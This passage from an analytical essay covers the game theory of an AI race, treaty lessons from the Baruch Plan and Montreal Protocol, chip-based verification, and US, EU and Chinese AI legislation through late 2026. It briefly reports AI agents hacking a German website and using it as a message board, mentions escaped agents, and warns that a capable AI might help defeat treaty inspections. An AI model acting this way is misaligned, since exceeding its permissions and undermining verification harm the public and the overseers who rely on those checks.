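A now prefers to hold back if B does, because winning isn't worth a one-in-five chance of catastrophe, but A still prefers to race if B races. Game theorists call this an *assurance game*. Both sides hold back if each trusts the other to do so, and otherwise both race.

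The first game turns into the second when the danger exceeds a threshold equal to the value of winning divided by the sum of that value and the harm of a catastrophe. Here the threshold is 10/(10 + 90), or 10%. If a catastrophe were 99 times as bad as winning is good, the threshold would be 1%. The harm of losing doesn't affect the threshold, which is surprising because people who favour racing talk mostly about how bad it would be if China won.

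The harm of losing does affect how much rivals must trust each other for an agreement to work. With the payoffs above, a side should hold back at 12% danger only if it is at least 81% sure that its rival will too. At 20% danger it needs to be at least 44% sure, and at 50% danger only 11%. A treaty can therefore hold between rivals who are quite suspicious of each other if both believe the danger is high.

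Someone who accepts the researchers' median estimate of 5% and the payoffs in these tables is still in a prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs also differ from person to person. A commenter on the post pointed out that a leader might expect superintelligence to save him from dying of old age, and would then value winning far more than the tables assume and accept more danger to win.

### Why shared danger may not be enough

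To cooperate, both sides have to believe in the danger, and each has to know that the other does. Suppose China puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% and the United States puts it at 5%. The Americans will race whatever China does. If the Chinese know this, they will race too, although they would have preferred a mutual pause. In a RAND study, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) assume that both countries have the same information and see the same risks. Even then, they find that countries may race when the perceived risks exceed the advantage of being first, though cooperation becomes more stable.

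A government may also fear its rival as much as it fears extinction. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) gives an example in which the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one and either lose control of it or dominate everyone else if the United States holds back. A government that considers these outcomes equally bad will build, because that carries the lower risk. If inspections cut the 20% to 5%, the same government would hold back, even if it cared no more about humanity than before.

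Katzke and Futerman think that the race to build superintelligence is an assurance game for anyone who accepts the usual reasons for racing. If the first country to build it could defeat every other army, its rivals would have reason to attack its data centres before it finished. A machine that powerful would be deadly if its makers lost control of it, and the few people commanding it could overthrow their own government. These are good reasons to doubt that winning the race is worth much, but they don't show that leaders share that doubt.

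Unequal rivals are harder to bring together than equal ones. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) modelled a leader and a laggard, assuming that a racer who wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. Two of the seven researchers belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The results below follow from their equations when the winner takes everything and both sides are fairly sure that superintelligence is possible. The harm from a catastrophe is expressed as a multiple of the value of winning safely.

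| Who is ahead | Cost of catastrophe | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Below 1.6 | Both race |
| Nobody | 1.6 to 8.9 | Both pause if they trust each other |
| Nobody | Above 8.9 | Both pause, even without trust |
| One side, with an 88% chance of winning | 1.4 to 3.6 | The leader pauses and the laggard races |

In the last row, the leader is likely to win even at a careful pace, so it can risk a pause. The laggard has little chance unless it cuts corners while the leader waits. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a laboratory study, found that people playing a simplified race also tended to cut corners when they were behind. An agreement therefore has to offer the laggard something, such as a share of the benefits or protection against domination by the leader.

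### What groups do when they share a danger

Laboratory experiments can show whether people cooperate when game theory suggests they could. In *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change* (2008), the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues divided 180 students into groups of six. Each student received €40 and could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a shared account in each of ten rounds. Each group had to collect €120, or €20 per person. If it fell short, its members risked losing everything they had kept.

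| Chance of loss if the group fell short | Average kept by a student who paid nothing in a failed group | Kept by a student who paid €20 in a successful group | Groups that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | €20 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | €20 | 0 of 10 |

When the loss was 90% likely, reaching the target was clearly worth the money, yet half the groups failed, some of them narrowly. When the loss was only 10% likely, the students were right to keep their money, because reaching the target cost more than they could expect to lose. Rivals who think an AI catastrophe is unlikely may refuse an agreement that requires large sacrifices for the same reason, but still accept one that requires only small sacrifices.

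In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) studied a different kind of doubt. They put 400 students into 40 groups of ten. Each student could buy up to 20 chips for the group, the first ten at €0.10 each and the rest at €1 each. Every chip earned each member of the group €0.05, but if the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. An equal share of the 150 chips cost €6. Before buying, the students could propose a target and make nonbinding pledges.

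Of the 20 groups that knew the target, 18 reached it. Ten of the 20 didn't know how large the loss would be, only that it was between €10 and €20, and all ten succeeded. In the other 20 groups, the target was a random number between 100 and 200, drawn with a spinning wheel after the students had paid. All of these groups failed. They bought about 79 chips on average, and 16 of them bought too few to have any chance of success.

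The reason is that one more chip can do much less for its buyer when the target is uncertain. If the target is known to be 150 and 149 chips are on the table, the next chip saves its buyer €15. If the target could be anywhere from 100 to 200, a chip bought in that range lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. It costs €1 and brings its buyer about €0.20, although it is worth €2 to the group. So each student hopes that somebody else will buy it, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma again.

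This is bad news for an agreement on AI, because nobody knows how capable a system must be before people lose control of it. A company that profits from each new model can always tell itself that the next one is still safe. A treaty can set its own limit, such as a cap on the computing used to train a system, but each party will suspect that the real danger starts well above it.

On the other hand, doubt about the size of the loss did not reduce cooperation in the experiment, so governments may not need to agree on whether AI could kill everyone or a billion people. Tests that show roughly where the danger starts would be more useful to them. In a later experiment, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg found that groups cooperated when doubt about the threshold was small and failed to cooperate when it was large. Better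 tests of dangerous abilities could therefore help diplomats reach agreements, as well as helping engineers.

Experiments with students playing for a few euros are weak evidence of how governments would behave. The AI race has fewer leading players than these groups had members, and the players can watch each other for years, which should make cooperation easier. But an AI rival might gain a lasting advantage by refusing to cooperate, which no student could. It would be unwise to count on accidents to bring rivals together. In a newer experiment by Milinski and Stefania Innocenti, repeated damage did not reliably make groups cooperate more, according to the Max Planck Society's *‘Extortionate’ free riders undermine climate protection*.

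### The Baruch Plan and the Montreal Protocol

In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with an American plan to control atomic energy. An international authority would own or manage every mine and plant that could supply material for a bomb, and its inspectors could go anywhere. No country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only after the system was working.

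The Soviet Union had no bomb and was trying hard to build one. Under Baruch's plan, it would have had to open its territory and stop its own work while the Americans still had their weapons. Its delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that countries first ban and destroy all atomic weapons and then arrange controls. That would have required the Americans to disarm before anyone could check on the Soviets. Inspection also threatened Stalin's government, which treated foreigners with access to its factories as spies. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained when the UN's atomic commission approved Baruch's plan that December. The plan was never adopted, and the Soviets tested a bomb in 1949.

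A fairer order of concessions might not have saved the plan, since Stalin wanted his own bomb and many American officials were in no hurry to give theirs up. But the proposed order made the plan easy to refuse. Two weeks after Baruch's speech, the United States began a series of atomic tests at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, which probably made agreement harder.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that destroy the ozone layer. It succeeded in large part because it served the interests of the biggest player, the United States, and of DuPont, the largest CFC producer. Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) cites an American government estimate that cutting CFCs would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it benefits of roughly $1.4 trillion, mainly by preventing skin cancer, even if no other country joined.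 DuPont was working on substitutes that it could expect to sell, and it came to support international limits.

Few companies made CFCs, and governments reported how much their countries produced, imported and exported. Scientists could also measure the chemicals in the air. After 2012 the amount of one of them fell more slowly than scientists expected, which showed that emissions had risen. Researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the Chinese government acted.

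Rich countries cut first, which suited poorer countries that had done little to cause the problem. The poorer countries got ten extra years and, from 1990, money to help them change. The first agreement only halved the use of the main CFCs over about a decade, and governments tightened it once substitutes proved affordable. By also restricting members' trade in these chemicals with countries that stayed out, the treaty turned a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. As Barrett and Dannenberg explain, a country that loses more from such restrictions than it gains by refusing to cooperate will want to join if it expects the others to join too.

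AI looks more like the atomic bomb than like CFCs in what rivals think they can gain from it. Training an AI system also leaves nothing in the air to measure. But AI looks more like CFCs in that only a few companies make the advanced chips it requires. Members of an AI treaty could copy the CFC treaty's trade restrictions by selling those chips only to one another. They could also copy its gradual schedule, starting with limits that require little sacrifice and agreeing in advance on the evidence that would justify stricter ones.

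### Washington and Beijing in late 2026

The American and Chinese governments have begun to talk, but they have conceded very little. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to hold new talks on AI safety, according to Chow (2026) in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, he urged that AI stay under human control, while President Trump resisted curbs, The Business Times reported in *‘Under human control’* (2026). The two sides were more flexible in private, discussing the same kind of safeguards that Trump was rejecting in public, according to Roytburg (2026) in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*.

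The September summit produced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for the two governments to tell each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official announcements, which are almost identical except that the American one refers to "Super Intelligence". Trump prefers that name for AI of every kind, so the phrase doesn't mean that the two governments have agreed to discuss machines far more capable than people.

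Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They discussed superintelligence without defining it and agreed on "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, and that China's account called for AI to remain "always under human control". The next day the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders wanted humans involved in every military decision that uses AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. Neither government has explained how the pledge would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans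 in charge of military AI*, 2026).

If an AI agent attacks a Chinese power grid by accident, a quick call through an incident channel might prevent a war. The talks can also help each government learn what the other fears, which matters in an assurance game. But none of this limits what either country builds. A government racing towards superintelligence can easily endorse "human control", because it will also say that it intends to stay in control. Just before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, which Chinese officials could take as a sign that it still means to win.

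These meetings are some evidence that the governments could agree on a treaty, since two years ago they had hardly any such contacts to build on. Stronger evidence would be a concession that puts the side making it at a disadvantage, such as admitting inspectors to a data centre or delaying a valuable system.

### Whether companies could slow down together

In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon supported the idea, and more than 1,300 computer scientists asked the American government to back an international effort to develop the necessary tools. Critics suspected that government intervention would mainly protect the leading companies from competition.

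In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked whether two companies that care only about profit could slow AI development without a government forcing them to. In their model, each company chooses its pace while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the more advanced company's AI gets ahead of what researchers know how to make safe, both companies face a growing chance of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

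If the chance of losing everything is low, the companies race. If it is high enough, the leader waits for safety research to catch up, because a bigger lead isn't worth the danger. In between, either can happen, depending on what each company expects the other to do. Faster safety research and more patient owners make restraint more likely, though even very fast safety research doesn't rule out a race.

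So a slowdown among companies is possible in principle, even without altruism. It would be easier if executives also cared about the lives at stake, a motive the model leaves out. Secrecy is the weak point, because a company can use its best systems internally for months before releasing them. The longer it can hide its progress, the larger the lead it can build before a rival reacts. A rule requiring companies to disclose what they have built would help, even if it didn't limit what they could build.

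American competition law is another obstacle. A company may decide on its own to slow down, even after seeing a rival do the same, but an agreement between competitors to hold back products can be illegal. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to such an agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption for talks about safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

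The subscribers' complaint has some basis, because companies that agree to release less can charge more and could conveniently use "safety" as an excuse. In November the US Chamber of Commerce published *AI & Antitrust*, in which most of the competition experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A law that sets the same pace for everyone would avoid the problem, because the companies would be obeying a rule rather than making a deal. It would also bind companies that never supported the slowdown.

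### Checking a treaty through its chips

Countries will not hold back for long if they can't tell whether their rivals are cheating. The most promising way to check is through advanced chips, because training a leading AI system takes tens of thousands or more and very few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most of the chips, Taiwan's TSMC manufactures nearly all of the best ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only established supplier of the machines that print their finest patterns.

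A treaty organisation could start by recording every chip at the factory, along with the data centre that receives it. Inspectors could then count the chips on site and compare the data centre's electricity use with the work its operator reports. They would also need to know what the chips are doing, because the same hardware can train a new system or run an existing one. One possibility is to limit the connections between groups of chips, so that the chips can still serve customers but can't easily be combined to train a much larger system.

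Even with good records, inspectors could miss enough chips to matter. Suppose the world has 10 million advanced chips and a dangerous system takes 100,000. If inspectors track 99% of the chips, the remaining 1% is just enough for one such system. China could also make more of its own chips, and chips made before the treaty would be harder to find than new ones.

Progress in software is a more serious threat. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a system that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 550 in five years, few enough to hide in a warehouse. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists further difficulties, such as detecting a training run spread over many sites and deciding what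 counts as an AI chip. It also warns that a highly capable AI might help a cheat defeat the checks. Verification is therefore likely to work best in the early years of a treaty, and some of the methods need research long before anyone signs.

Inspection is also politically difficult. Katzke and Futerman cite research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman on why arms control is so rare. Inspectors have to see enough to catch cheating without learning secrets that would help their own side in a war, and often no arrangement allows both. Katzke and Futerman expect this to rule out a treaty on military AI in general, since armies and businesses use much the same systems for many purposes. They are more hopeful about a treaty on superintelligence, because building it would take unusually large projects that a country could keep separate from its military computers. They admit that this advantage would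 shrink if smaller or scattered data centres were enough to build it.

### A detailed treaty and its critics

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded, have drafted one of the most complete proposals, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans any training run using more than 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, about a twentieth of what outside analysts think OpenAI used for GPT-4, released in 2023. Owners would have to register any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s and place it under monitoring. If the coalition's technical body could not confirm what the chips were doing, their owner would have to switch them off, and inspectors would check that they stayed off.

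Because better software could defeat limits on hardware, the draft also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the treaty harder to verify. People could keep using existing AI systems. The proposal presents the treaty as workable if governments adopted it now, but acknowledges that the political will is missing and that new methods of building AI could weaken it.

Critics of a ban usually begin with China. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, whom Roussel and colleagues quote, wrote in 2025 that stopping would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China". His point about China is an objection to the United States stopping alone. The draft is meant to avoid that by binding both countries, so it can be only as effective as its inspections.

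The breadth of the draft treaty is harder to defend. Sixteen chips fit in a couple of ordinary servers, so the rules would reach universities and small businesses. The ban on research would have to cover what people write and discuss as well as what they build. The chip limit is this low because a looser one would soon be out of date. But every extension of the rules gives governments another reason to refuse and exposes more secrets to inspectors. A treaty that covered only the few largest projects would be easier to sign but would fail sooner. It might still be the better choice if the years it gained were used for safety research and stronger methods of inspection.

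### What to do if others refuse

The claim that one country's restraint "prevents nothing" is usually too strong. Suppose three developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, for a total of about 5.9%. If one stops and the others carry on as before, the total falls to about 4%. The claim is closer to the truth if all the danger comes from whoever builds superintelligence first, because a leader six months ahead can then delay the danger by only about six months, however long it pauses. The leader would gain less if its rivals sped up or cared less about safety, and the calculation should also include the harm that one-sided restraint can do.

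A country that can't persuade its rivals should therefore start with measures that don't depend on them.

| Measure | If no rival joins | If rivals do the same |
|---|---|---|
| Publish safety research | Helps, because rivals can use the results | More research, with less duplication |
| Protect AI systems from theft | Helps, by keeping dangerous systems away from criminals and reckless rivals | Fewer places to steal from |
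| Strengthen defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases | Helps, whoever causes the attack | Helps more, because outbreaks and attacks cross borders |
| Test systems and require incident reports | Helps with domestic systems and provides evidence for later talks | Shows roughly where the danger starts |
| Limit the size of training runs | Delays the danger by no more than the country's lead | Can delay it for years, if inspections work |
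| Pause for a long time | Much the same, at a higher cost | The largest possible delay |

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States concentrate on measures of the first kind, so that it can withstand a dangerous period, however fast AI develops, and keep its options open. This is a sensible precaution in case diplomacy fails. It would help less against a superintelligence that nobody could control, because good defences against hackers and germs might not stop it.

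For the last two rows of the table, a country can make a conditional promise. Its legislature could pass a limit on training runs that takes effect only when named rivals adopt the same limit and admit inspectors. The Montreal Protocol worked this way, coming into force only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled, had joined. A country loses little by making such a promise if nobody accepts it. In a prisoner's dilemma the promise will probably fail, because a rival gains by accepting it and then cheating if it can. In an assurance game the promise gives a nervous rival a reason to believe that it won't be holding back alone, which is what the rival most needs.

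## Judging whether laws can be passed and enforced in time

A legislature can offer rivals a conditional limit on AI only if it can pass one, and critics doubt that it can. They argue that legislatures work slowly while AI systems change every few months, that companies lobby hard, and that few legislators know much about AI. They conclude that a bill against catastrophic risk will probably fail, and that one that passes will probably take effect too late.

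The record of the US Congress gives plenty of reason to doubt that AI laws can be passed in time. At the end of 2025, the law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2025) listed only one enacted AI law, on intimate images published without consent. The count leaves out AI rules inside larger bills, such as the provisions on military AI in that year's defence act. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the eleven AI bills cleared by committee that summer had reached the House floor. The Senate was in recess until 14 September while reports of escaped AI agents accumulated, according to Irwin (2026), in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*. Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, said he had spent four years learning about AI from experts and companies, and was "not sure everyone in Congress has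 been doing the same" (Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*).

American states have moved faster. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on the most advanced AI, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes, and the first of these laws followed a well-known failure.

### From a veto in California to laws in three states

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047. It covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train and took more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. Few if any models had reached that threshold. Developers would have had to write a safety plan before training, be able to shut the model down, and hire outside auditors every year. They would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as a weapon that caused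 mass casualties or a cyberattack that did $500 million of damage.

Google, Meta, OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that rules about national security belong to the federal government. Other opponents, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, worried about developers who publish their models for anyone to modify, since those developers can't control what others do with the models. Bengio supported the bill. In August Wiener dropped a planned state agency, criminal penalties for lying to it, and the attorney general's power to sue over careless safety practices before any harm occurred. Anthropic, which had asked for many of the changes, then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

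The state Senate had passed an earlier version by 32 votes to 1. The Assembly passed the amended bill by 48 to 16 and the Senate accepted the changes by 30 to 9, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that the bill regulated models based on their size and cost, without considering how people used them. He argued that a smaller model could be just as dangerous, so the law might give the public a false sense of security. In the same message, he agreed with Wiener that the state shouldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

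Newsom also announced that Li and other experts would advise him on better rules. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, began in January 2025 as a modest measure to protect whistleblowers and plan a public computing centre. In July he expanded it to require the largest companies to disclose their safety practices, using recommendations from the governor's experts, according to his office's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Business groups again argued for federal rules instead, and OpenAI asked the governor to let companies comply by meeting federal or European standards. Anthropic endorsed the bill. It passed both chambers by wide margins, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after his veto.

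New York's RAISE Act passed the Senate 58 to 1 and the Assembly 119 to 22 in June 2025. That version banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Technology companies and investors complained that separate state rules would burden developers and drive them away. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December, after its sponsors agreed to replace much of the text with language close to California's. The changes removed the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

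| | SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed | SB 53, in force since January 2026 | RAISE Act as amended, due in January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Within 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audits | Yes | No | No |
| Ability to shut the model down | Yes | No | No |
| Legal duty to prevent critical harm | Yes | No | No |
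| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used for training, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

In both states, the legislature approved strict duties by a large majority and the governor stopped them. The governors were a bigger obstacle than slow or timid legislators, although some legislators may have voted more boldly because they expected the governor to intervene.

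The evidence that the failed bill made the later ones possible is strongest for SB 53. The veto led Newsom to convene the experts, and the same senator turned their recommendations into a bill that the governor could sign without reversing himself. The link is weaker for New York's RAISE Act, though its first version shared many ideas with SB 1047 and its final version copied SB 53. But California might have passed a disclosure law without SB 1047, perhaps sooner. Leading AI companies had promised governments at a 2024 summit in Seoul that they would publish safety plans, and the European Union was preparing similar requirements. Both state laws still lack the parts of SB 1047 that would have restrained companies most.

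Disclosure laws also cover only what they define as an incident. Irwin relays a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents hacked a German website in May 2026 and used it as a message board, and that company officials kept quiet for weeks after finding out. SB 53 was already in force, but its definition of a critical incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe, or a model that deceives its own developer in a way that shows a greater catastrophic risk. If agents take over a website but hurt nobody, that may not qualify. Even when a company must report, the report goes to the state's emergency office, not to the public.

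### Overriding the states

Companies that dislike state laws can ask Congress to override them, which lawyers call *preemption*. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on most state regulation of AI as part of a budget bill, and in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. That December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* found that preemption also divided the parties on bills to protect children online.

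There is a reasonable case for a single national rule. A company releases the same model in every state, and fifty definitions of a serious incident would add legal work without making anyone safer. But a national rule becomes a problem when Congress cancels state rules and puts little in their place.

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have suspended state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026), and industry and labour groups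 also opposed it (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, 2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal plan so far for the safety of advanced AI, but judged that it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so many state laws.

The sponsors responded in July by introducing the core of the draft as the FRONTIER Act, which would override state laws only on the catastrophic risks it covered. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan credits this change with winning over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had objected to the June draft. In September Senate negotiators were working on another plan, which would have let the federal government block unsafe models but would also have overridden state AI laws (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By December the three main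 proposals all left stronger state laws in place, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

The shift may have lost the bill some Republican support. Three members from each party had introduced the FRONTIER Act in July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). In December, Obernolte had not formally joined the revised version, though Trahan was still talking to him.

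Both sides are also spending on elections. Leading the Future, a political group that wants light national rules in place of state ones, said it raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the Assembly and then ran for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Neither sum is a total for its side, and neither includes ordinary lobbying. In their newsletter, Hashim and colleagues expect spending in the 2028 elections to far exceed spending in the 2026 midterms.

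### Three federal bills

Each of the proposals before Congress in early December 2026 would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced AI and let the government block a dangerous model. They differ in how much a company must do before it releases a model.

| Bill | Backers | Main requirement | Who tests the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan (Democrat) | Evaluation, but no binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations |
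| MONITOR Act | Schiff (Democrat) | Government approval before release | Independent organisations |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Jacobs and Beyer (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) | Government safety standards, which a model must meet | Government evaluators inside the companies |

The July version of the FRONTIER Act would require developers to publish a report on each new model's abilities, intended uses and risks, and to tell the Commerce Department about serious safety incidents. Large developers would also have to report catastrophic risks from models they used only internally, which would close a gap that worries many researchers. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) lists fines of up to $1 million per violation for each day it continues. A company that ignored the law for a year could owe $365 million for one violation, whereas under SB 53 it might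 owe $1 million.

Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues think its licensing system would in effect write the Trump administration's existing practice into law. That could make the act easier to pass than it sounds, because companies would give up less than they would have a year earlier.

They consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. It would make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to outsiders, and it would let the government's AI testing agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), limit how fast a company's models gain abilities. CAISI could also require human oversight of AI research, which might amount to a ban on fully automated research. Representative Sara Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs,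 Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)).

The SAFE AI Act's weakness is its timing. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the law passed, but most other measures would start 18 months later. Bills that have not passed lapse when the present Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs in a Congress that Democrats control, under a president who can veto it. If it were signed by July 2027, most of it would take effect by January 2029.

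Enforcement depends on staffing as well as dates. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which comments on a related plan to check models before release, says the requirement could be enforced only as far as CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every release. It adds that with about five leading companies to check, government testers might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private ones. This favours the SAFE draft's approach, provided that Congress pays for the testers. If CAISI had too few engineers, it would have to choose between approving models it had barely examined and delaying releases.

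### How long Europe and China took

The European Union's AI Act shows how long a thorough law can take. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, with a list of risky uses such as hiring and credit scoring. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how legislators then scrambled to add rules for general-purpose models. The act entered into force in August 2024, and the rules for general-purpose models applied from August 2025. The Commission gained the power to fine the developers of those models in August 2026, more than five years after it proposed the act.

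Dozens of European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked in 2025 for a two-year pause in the EU's AI rules. That November, the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for risky uses from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. There was a practical reason for the delay, because the technical standards that companies needed were late. The proposed delay has little bearing on catastrophic risk because it left largely in place the duties on the most powerful general-purpose models, including the duty to assess and reduce risks such as loss of control.

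China can issue rules much faster. Its interim measures on generative AI took effect in August 2023, less than nine months after ChatGPT's release, and required providers of influential public services to undergo a security assessment. But the measures focus on chatbot output that reaches the public, and they exempt systems that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public, so a dangerous system inside a laboratory could fall outside them. A general AI law has taken longer. The Chinese cabinet put one on its legislative agenda in 2023. On 3 November 2026, the country's economic planning agency was still promising to speed up AI legislation, this time with safety standards for the whole life of a system, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026).

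### What a one-in-five chance of passage is worth

A bill's value can be estimated by multiplying the steps it has to get through, as with the licensing treaty. Suppose the danger is 5%. The bill has a 20% chance of passing, a 50% chance of being in force before the dangerous system exists if it passes, and would then cut the danger by a tenth:

0.20 × 0.50 × 0.10 × 5% = 0.05 percentage points

That is a 1 in 2,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. By Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures, this chance would be worth about $320 billion to Americans if the danger falls within the next decade and would be as deadly as they assume.

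The effect of an 18-month delay in the law's start date depends on when the dangerous system might arrive. If the system will arrive within six years, with every date equally likely, and the law was due to start in three, the delay lowers the chance that the law starts in time from 50% to 25% and halves its value. If the system will arrive within three years and the law was due to start after 18 months, the same delay makes the law useless. With a ten-year window and a planned start after five years, the chance falls only from 50% to 35%.

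| Case | Passes | In time | Cut in the danger | Fall in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 20% | 50% | 10% | 0.05 points |
| Start slips by 18 months, six-year window | 20% | 25% | 10% | 0.025 points |
| Start slips by 18 months, ten-year window | 20% | 35% | 10% | 0.035 points |
| The bill has the average bill's chance | 2% | 50% | 10% | 0.005 points |
| The bill is certain to pass | 100% | 50% | 10% | 0.25 points |

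Emergency powers can recover part of the effect a law loses by starting late. If they supply half of the law's effect and start on the original date, while the rest starts 18 months later, risk in the six-year case falls by about 0.038 points instead of 0.025. For a bill like the SAFE draft, the strength of its emergency powers may matter as much as anything in its permanent rules.

The 20% is generous for any one bill, since only about 2% of the bills introduced in a recent Congress became law. A serious bipartisan proposal should do better, and its main provisions may pass as part of another bill. But anyone adding up the value of three competing bills should remember that Congress will pass at most one.

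A member with the deciding vote should use the last row, because the bill's earlier odds no longer matter for that vote. Even for everyone else, a low chance of passage is a poor reason to vote against a bill, because most of the law's costs also arise only if it passes. The odds do affect whether to spend time and money on the campaign. Raising the chance of passage from 20% to 21% would add 0.0025 points, worth about $16 billion on the same figures, before subtracting 1% of the law's cost. A donor could justify a $100 million campaign on those terms. But the calculation assumes that the bill would help. If one in four bills that pass raised the danger by as much as the others lowered it, perhaps by overriding better state laws, the expected benefit would be half as large.

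### Whether legislators can move faster, and whether they should

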